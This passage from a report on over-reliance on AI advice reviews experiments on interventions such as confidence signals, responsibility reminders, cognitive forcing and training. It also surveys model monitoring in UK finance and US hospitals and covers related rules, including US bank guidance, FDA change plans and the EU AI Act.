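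A reassuring signal can also discourage checking. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. That saves time while the confidence is justified. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that a better understanding of a system's accuracy figure did not necessarily improve how people relied on the system. The traffic light may therefore have had more effect than the benchmark score, but only a trial that tests them separately could confirm this.

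### Who is responsible for the diagnosis

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu changed what physicians were told about responsibility but not the advice they received. In their 2026 trial, they randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group. Each physician diagnosed ten vignettes from China's medical licensing exam, saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and reasoning for each, and could revise their own diagnosis if it differed from ChatGPT's.

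Three groups read a statement dividing responsibility between physicians and the AI's developers. In the "dynamic" version, a reminder of responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 15 points |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 19 points |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 38 points |
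| Dynamic | 71.7% | 4 points |

The dynamic group's accuracy was 12.5 points higher than the control group's (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Making physicians fully responsible had no detectable effect, but the interval (−8.9 to 9.8 points) does not rule out a moderate one. Shared responsibility may have lowered accuracy, but that result could be due to chance.

Liu and Wu don't report results separately for right and wrong advice, so neither c nor w is known. The dynamic and equal groups did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with the AI or revised their diagnoses, though both did so more often than the other two groups. The first diagnoses of the dynamic and equal groups were also about equally accurate. But the dynamic group's final accuracy was 22 points higher, so its physicians were probably better at choosing when to change their minds.

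Responsibility may not have been the reason, because a reminder at the moment of disagreement also interrupts the physician. A group told only to check the case again would show whether the interruption alone was enough. Nobody in the trial faced real liability, and the groups were small. The researchers registered their analysis plan before collecting data but entered the trial in a clinical registry only afterwards.

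### Thinking before accepting the advice

*Cognitive forcing* means arranging a decision so that people have to think for themselves before they settle on an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 participants from Mechanical Turk. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then update their answer. Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these designs with having no AI and with two ordinary displays that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

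Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table covers the first step, identifying the ingredient. Its last row is a rough calculation from the published averages, which don't separate out the results for correct advice.

| | No AI | Ordinary display | Forced thinking |
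|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the advice was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Forcing participants to think reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI when the AI's advice was wrong. It also seems to have lowered their accuracy by about five points when the advice was right. Because the AI gave three right suggestions for every wrong one, the gain and the loss almost cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

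If the model got worse and was wrong half the time, and people reacted to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiment, those with the ordinary display would be correct about 40% of the time, those with no AI about 45%, and those with forced thinking about 47%. On these figures, a bank that tested forced thinking on a new model would see no benefit and might drop it, even though it would help once the model got worse.

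None of the three designs was significantly better than the others, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. Each participant used only two of the designs, which makes a modest difference easy to miss.

Participants found forced thinking more complex than the ordinary displays, rating it 2.95 out of 5 on average compared with 2.64. They also trusted and preferred it slightly less on average, but these differences were not significant. Across all designs, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. An institution that chooses a display by asking staff which one they prefer could therefore choose a worse one.

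Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys demanding mental work. They conclude that forced thinking mainly helped the half who scored higher. When the advice was wrong, forced thinking raised the share of cases in which that half got both ingredients right from 2% to 11%. The other half went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But the two halves improved almost equally at finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient, by 21 and 17 points, so the evidence that the benefit is unequal is fairly weak. The higher-scoring half also liked and trusted the forced-thinking designs less than the ordinary ones, while the other half did not.

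Changing how a model explains its answers may take less effort from users. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists relied on a language model more appropriately when it gave step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though doctors are familiar with that format.

### Warnings on unusual cases

A model is often least reliable on cases unlike its training data, and software can flag many of these as soon as they arrive. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested whether such flags help people who can adjust a model's numerical prediction. Ideally, people would adjust the prediction slightly on ordinary cases and more on unusual ones.

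Without help, participants adjusted the model's predictions too similarly for ordinary and unusual cases. Those who saw both kinds of case ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those who saw only one. Warnings on unusual cases reduced this error by 35% on average, endorsements on ordinary cases reduced it by 28%, and the two together reduced it by 49%. The flags also helped in a further experiment with cases only slightly outside the range of the training data.

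In this task, over-reliance means adjusting too little and under-reliance means adjusting too much. The average error in *Warnings and Endorsements* combines the two, so it doesn't show how much each changed. Still, a warning that merely made people distrust the model everywhere would have increased their errors on ordinary cases, and the overall improvement suggests that any such increase was small.

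These flags don't require outcome data, which is a great advantage for a bank that has to wait two years for it. But real models have many features, and checking each one separately can miss an odd combination. For example, many borrowers are 21 and many have spent 15 years with one employer, but a record with both is probably a mistake.

### Practice and teaching

An institution can train people beforehand instead of adding something to each decision. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had people practise finding an AI's faults, which they call debugging. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on eight reviews in ten. After ten reviews, three of the four groups did eight debugging tasks. They corrected the words that the AI had highlighted as its reasons, decided whether its advice was right,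 and then learned the answers. The fourth group judged eight more reviews as usual. Everyone then judged ten more reviews.

The table shows the average for the debugging groups.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 38% | 30% |
| Kept a right first answer when the advice was wrong | 64% | 61% |

Participants became less willing to accept correct advice and no better at resisting wrong advice. Only the drop in overall accuracy was statistically significant, and debugging may not have caused it, because the changes did not differ significantly between the four groups. People spent an average of 51 minutes on the study, so some may have been tired.

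Participants trusted the AI too little even before the training. They thought it had been right on 5.8 of the first ten reviews, when it had been right on eight. The debugging tasks then showed them an AI that was wrong half the time. The rate of switching to correct advice fell most among those who saw its failures first, from 43% to 29%. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) also found that the effect of training depends on people's initial beliefs. Their tutorial helped people who had overrated their own performance, but it could make reliance worse among those who had underrated it.

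General lessons about AI cost less than practice with a particular system. Chiang and Yin studied such lessons with lay users in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022). *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025) reports an experiment in which some high-school seniors read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and its proper use. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and the text did not reduce this rate. A short text is a weak form of teaching, but it is close to what many employers could realistically give their staff.

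### When the advice gets worse

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) is one of the few studies to test a remedy for over-reliance while the advice was getting worse. Its 131 participants sorted 216 images into two categories, first alone and then, in a second session, with what they believed was AI advice. The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy then fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45% over the next 72, and returned to 90% for the rest. Before starting, both groups of participants were told that the AI was very good but might make some errors. One group was also told to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

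The researchers measured performance with d′ ("d-prime"), which is zero for guessing and rises as people get better at telling the categories apart. In both groups, d′ fell from about 2.0 to 1.3 or 1.4 while the advice was poor. Over the whole session, wrong advice lowered d′ by 0.64 in the cautious group and 0.68 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Right advice raised it by about 1.4 in the cautious group and 1.5 in the other, and the evidence for this small difference was stronger. The instruction therefore did little to reduce over-reliance and slightly reduced the benefit of good advice.

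Both groups accepted about 77% of the advice, so the main problem was that the instruction barely changed people's behavior. By the time the advice got worse, participants had already seen it succeed on dozens of images. Peters and Scharlau think this result is relevant to the disclaimers that chatbots display before people use them. They had also expected participants to do better after the bad phase than before it, because they had seen more errors, but performance only returned to its earlier level.

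The other remedies have not had a test like this, but their designs suggest how they could fail. A confidence signal may be the most dangerous, because distribution shift can make the signal wrong too. Suppose a model makes ten errors in 100 cases, and a traffic light showing its confidence is red for eight of them and green for two. Without the light, a reviewer accepts 70% of wrong advice, or seven errors. With it, she accepts 40% of wrong advice marked red and 95% of wrong advice marked green, or about five errors. A concept shift then adds 20 errors in cases that still look ordinary and get a green light. If she responds to the light as before, she accepts about 24 of the 30 errors, compared with 21 without it.

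A stated accuracy figure can also go out of date. Accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to performance on data from a different distribution, as He and colleagues point out. Updating the figure helps, but only as quickly as the outcomes of new cases become known.

Warnings on unusual cases should work best under covariate shift, since they appear whenever new kinds of people arrive. Endorsements are riskier because, in the invented bank's concept shift, the applications don't change, so every applicant would still receive an endorsement.

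Forced thinking and reminders of responsibility depend less directly on old data, but they do depend on the reviewer, whose knowledge may be as old as the model's training data. A loan officer with outdated knowledge may think hard about an application and still reach the same outdated answer as the model. A reminder that appears only when she and the model disagree would not appear in that case. Both remedies are more promising where the reviewer has newer information than the model, such as a doctor who has just examined the patient.

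Training could make people rely on a model too little, the opposite of the risk from a signal that stays green too long. The debugging tasks showed people an AI that was wrong half the time, but the AI they were using was right 80% of the time, and they already underrated it. Such tasks might suit a model whose accuracy had fallen to 50%, but the institution would have to know about the fall to know when to train people.

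### Short trials and long use

The trials of these remedies all used vignettes or simulated tasks, and most gave people about an hour with the remedy. The experiment on meals took 15 minutes on average, and the physicians who saw traffic lights had one session of about 75 minutes. The closest field evidence is the experiment in which suppliers let some of their lenders adjust a model's credit limits. It shows that letting people override a model can help, but the lenders received no guidance on when to do so.

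Staff who use a remedy every day may get used to it. A doctor who has to answer before seeing the model's advice could learn to enter a quick guess and wait for the advice. Liu and Wu warn that people may also stop noticing reminders of responsibility. A delay of 30 seconds per scan would add 50 minutes to the day of a radiologist who reads 100 scans, and few departments could spare that time.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This would save time and might keep the interruption from becoming routine. To choose those cases, the institution would need a second model that predicts when people and the first model will err together, and distribution shift could make the second model inaccurate too.

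A hospital could test a remedy on real work by turning it on and off at random, preferably for decisions whose outcomes are known quickly, and recording each doctor's answer before and after the model's advice. It couldn't plant errors in the advice for real patients, so it would have to wait for the model to make mistakes. If the model was 90% accurate and a ward handled 20 cases a day, collecting 100 errors would take about seven weeks. A trial lasting a year or more could also show whether the remedy still worked once staff were used to it.

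## Surveys of institutions and the rules they answer to

Few institutions publish the results of monitoring their own models, so an overview of a whole industry usually depends on surveys. Regulators and researchers have surveyed UK financial firms and US hospitals. The responses cover monitoring in some detail but hardly cover over-reliance, and much the same is true of the rules for these institutions.

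### UK banks and other financial firms

In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports that around 35% said their models were performing worse. The survey was voluntary and the results cover only 26 banks, so 35% is about nine banks. Those 26 held about 88% of UK bank assets, so the survey is a good guide to large banks but not to small ones.

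The banks could say whether the effect was small or large but gave no measurements. The timing also makes the answers hard to interpret. Britain had first locked down about five months earlier, so no lender could know how two-year loans from that spring would end, and mortgage payment holidays were keeping many struggling borrowers out of arrears. A bank that reported no decline may not have seen the errors yet, while a bank that reported one may have been thinking of a fraud model, which gets feedback within days or weeks. About 35% of banks said that the pandemic had increased their interest in machine learning projects, though the published results don't show whether these were the same banks.

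The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* concluded that banks needed to monitor and validate their models more continuously. Six years later, many firms still don't report doing so. The Bank ran its latest survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire. Of those 105, 94% had a firmwide AI policy or set of principles, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems.

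The apparent steep fall from the previous round may partly reflect changes in the survey. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 88% of firms using AI said they tracked accuracy or similar measures, and 72% said they tracked robustness and stability. But the questions were different, and a firm that calculates accuracy once, before launch, could truthfully have said yes in 2024 and no in 2026. Generative AI also made up 56% of the systems reported in 2026, and accuracy is harder to define for a chatbot that drafts emails than for a model that predicts default. The regulators warn that the respondents and the scope changed between rounds. A firm may also monitor its credit models closely and its chatbots not at all, and these figures don't separate the two.

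UK financial firms say they know less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems firms rated as most important in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. Just 24% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of their bought-in systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built, and 81% relied on contracts and assurances from the vendor. Such assurances are weak protection against distribution shift, because the vendor may have tested the model on other customers' data. For example, version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model had a much lower AUC at the hospitals that bought it than Epic had reported.

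These surveys address over-reliance only indirectly, by describing how firms design their systems. In 2024, firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous, so a person has some role in nearly all of them. These percentages don't measure how often that person notices a wrong output, and the firms may have no figures on it.

Firms also chose whether to take part. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) describes an open invitation to all firms, and the 196 that responded are a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands that the FCA regulates. Firms that monitor their systems were probably more likely to respond, in which case the true share that does so is below half.

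### US hospitals

The American Hospital Association's yearly survey is more reliable, since the association invites every US hospital and publishes response rates. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed the 2023 round. According to a University of Minnesota summary, about 65% of the 2,425 hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had checked their models for accuracy on local data and 44% for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients.

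By the 2024 round, 71% of hospitals used predictive models, according to a brief by ASTP (2025), the federal office for health information technology. The table shows what those hospitals said about local checks.

| Type of check | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

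ASTP puts the share of hospitals that checked their models' accuracy in 2023 at 80%, while Nong and colleagues put it at 61% using the same survey. The figures probably differ because ASTP included hospitals that had checked only some or a few of their models. Without those hospitals, ASTP's 2023 figures are 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias, almost the same as Nong and colleagues' figures.

The three answers in each row add up to 95% or more, so hardly any hospital said that it checked none of its models. But the last column shows that nearly one in five couldn't say whether anyone monitored the models after launch. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know, the hospital probably has no routine that would catch a failing model quickly.

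Hospitals could also answer "yes" after very different evaluations. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the questionnaire asked about evaluation with data from the hospital or its health system. A large system could test a model on pooled data, answer "yes" for every member, and miss the one hospital where the model works badly, as could easily have happened with the Epic model. A hospital could also answer "yes" if it tracked the AUC but not calibration.

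The response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. ASTP weighted the answers to correct for differences in size, location and other known characteristics, but weighting can't correct the results if careful hospitals reply more often. If none of the hospitals that didn't reply monitored most of their models, the share that did would be about 30%, not the 58% in the table. That extreme case is very unlikely, but the rise in accuracy checks from 63% to 71% in a year is small enough that a change in who responded could account for some of it.

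Hospitals that would benefit most from outside help are less likely to test their models locally. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than those that used models from their health record supplier. Testing was also more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger systems. A small independent hospital that buys a model may have neither the staff to test it nor enough patients for a precise result.

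### Police forces

Neither the US nor the UK appears to have an equivalent national survey of police forces that covers what share of their predictive models they have tested on local data, or what happened when they did.

The Washington Post's investigation of face recognition comes closest to a survey of whether institutions follow their own policies, though it used case records instead of questionnaires. It found that some police departments had arrested people without independent evidence, even though their policies required it. Those departments could still have answered yes to a survey that asked whether they had a policy. Similarly, the finding that 94% of UK financial firms have AI policies doesn't show how many follow them.

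### Guidance for US banks

In April 2026 US bank supervisors replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on managing models that they had used since 2011, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 jointly with two other federal agencies. The new guidance covers distribution shift fairly well without using the term. Its section on ongoing monitoring describes how a bank evaluates whether a model still performs as expected after possible changes in products, clients, market conditions or the relevance of its data. If the model does not, the bank may need to adjust or redevelop it. The agencies also describe comparing predictions with real outcomes as part of sound validation.

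The principles set no timetable for monitoring, so how often a bank monitors a model depends on the model's type, its importance and the availability of new data. This is sensible because models decayed at such different speeds in the back-tests, but it means that a bank could follow every principle and still take two years to discover a concept shift in its two-year loans.

The agencies say much less about over-reliance. They note that even an accurate model is risky if misused, and that users benefit from knowing a model's limits and supplementing its output with other information. They also recommend "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by independent experts with enough standing to get changes made. But those experts examine the model, so a loan officer who accepts 95% of its advice could go unexamined for years.

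The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It applies to smaller banks only if they are unusually exposed to model risk, for example because they have many complex models. It covers ordinary machine learning models but excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for ignoring it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. SR 11-7 was also guidance, so the legal change is smaller than it looks, but a bank that wants to cut its monitoring budget can now cite an explicit statement that it will not be criticised for ignoring the guidance.

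The OCC, which supervises national banks, also used its version, *Model Risk Management* (2026), to withdraw a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models. These models now fall under the general principles alone. The OCC says the agencies plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including the kinds of AI the guidance leaves out, so more specific guidance may follow.

The same principles apply to models a bank buys and models it builds. The bank should understand how the model works and keep checking it against outcomes, even if the vendor won't share the code or data. Of the UK firms surveyed, 54% named applying such principles to vendors' models as a difficulty.

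### Advance approval for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some machine learning models as medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining can be such a change, so a rule intended to protect patients can also keep an outdated model in use.

Congress created the *predetermined change control plan* in December 2022 so that manufacturers could update a device without a new FDA review each time. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can then make those changes. A plan for software that reads chest X-rays might, for example, allow retraining on images from new scanners as long as the updated version still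 passes a fixed set of tests.

Such plans suit changes that a manufacturer can foresee, such as new scanners, but few plans written in 2019 would have provided for Covid-19. A plan also permits updates to a model without requiring them, and it covers the software but not how doctors respond to it.

Many hospital models need no plan because the FDA doesn't review them. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely primarily on them. In effect, the clinician's ability to check a recommendation replaces FDA review. The experiment with biased models of respiratory failure is a reason to doubt that this ability is an adequate substitute, because clinicians who could see the basis for a prediction were misled almost as badly as those who couldn't.

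### The EU's AI Act and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse the output and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. High-risk uses include judging creditworthiness and several kinds of police risk assessment. Article 26 requires the bank or police force using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

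Article 14's awareness requirement is weak. In the experiment by Peters and Scharlau, telling people to stay cautious barely changed how they responded to advice that was getting worse. Article 14 also does not set a maximum for w, the share of wrong advice that people accept, or require anyone to measure it.

The Act is stricter about face recognition and similar systems for identifying people at a distance. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can waive this requirement for the police where they consider it disproportionate. Two reviewers should catch more errors than one, but if both have seen the software's suggestion, both may accept a weaker resemblance than they otherwise would, as Howard's volunteers did. Confirming a match also does not involve checking whether the person has an alibi.

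Distribution shift comes under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life. But the provider's customers hold the data on outcomes, so a software company can't learn which borrowers defaulted unless the banks tell it. Users must also monitor the system and report serious problems, though they might not recognise a slow loss of calibration as one. Like the FDA, the EU lets providers of systems that continue to learn specify some changes in advance and make them without a new assessment.

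None of these high-risk duties applies yet, so there is no evidence of what they achieve. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities have their own deadline. The exemption is odd given the risk of distribution shift, because the oldest models are among the most likely to be out of date, and owners who want to stay exempt have a reason not to redesign them.

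EU data protection law already limits some reliance on scores. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, supplied a score to a lender that refused someone a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused loans in almost all cases where the score was poor.

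The judgment makes it harder to avoid the law by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. But the test is how much the score influences the decision, and a lender might follow a score closely because it predicts well. A court that looked only at how often lenders followed the score would treat careful and careless lenders the same, as in the earlier example of the two police forces.

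### Whether human-oversight duties work

The best evidence that oversight can work comes from Allegheny County, where hotline workers corrected many scores that a software fault had made too low. No regulator had foreseen that fault, and a rule requiring staff to follow the score would have left those errors uncorrected. The experiment that let suppliers adjust a model's credit limits also supports the view that oversight can work. People affected by a decision may also want someone to hear their objections, which is a reason for oversight even if it catches few errors.

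In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that they fail. Some restrict decisions made solely by an algorithm, some stress that officials may override it, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". All rely on people to spot bad advice. Green cites experiments, including his own, in which people judged an algorithm's accuracy poorly and did not rely on it less when it was wrong. Overrides can also add bias, as they did in Kentucky's bail decisions.

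Green also objects that a rule putting a person in charge lets an agency feel justified in adopting a flawed algorithm and blame that person when things go wrong. He would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. Both the justification and the evidence would be subject to public review before the agency could go ahead.

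The two sides' evidence conflicts less than their conclusions do. Allegheny's workers could check scores against family records, while most people in the experiments had nothing similar to check against. A duty of oversight is therefore much more likely to work where the reviewer has independent information and time to use it, and few rules require either. Article 26 of the AI Act comes close by requiring competence, training, authority and support, but a well-trained loan officer with full authority still can't know which loans will default.

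Green is right to demand evidence in advance, but an agency would naturally test its reviewers with the model as it is at launch, when a reviewer who will be useful later can seem to add nothing. A better test would also include a degraded version of the model. Researchers can arrange this with invented cases.

Some financial regulators have also begun to doubt individual reviewers. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, consider it more important to keep overall accountability. Of the UK firms using AI in 2024, 84% had already met the formal part of this by naming someone accountable for it. In Liu and Wu's trial, telling physicians that they were fully responsible had no detectable effect on their diagnoses, but an executive can do more than an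 individual reviewer. A loan officer can only reject one application at a time, whereas an executive can order a back-test, pay for a random sample of loans to rejected applicants, or switch the model off.
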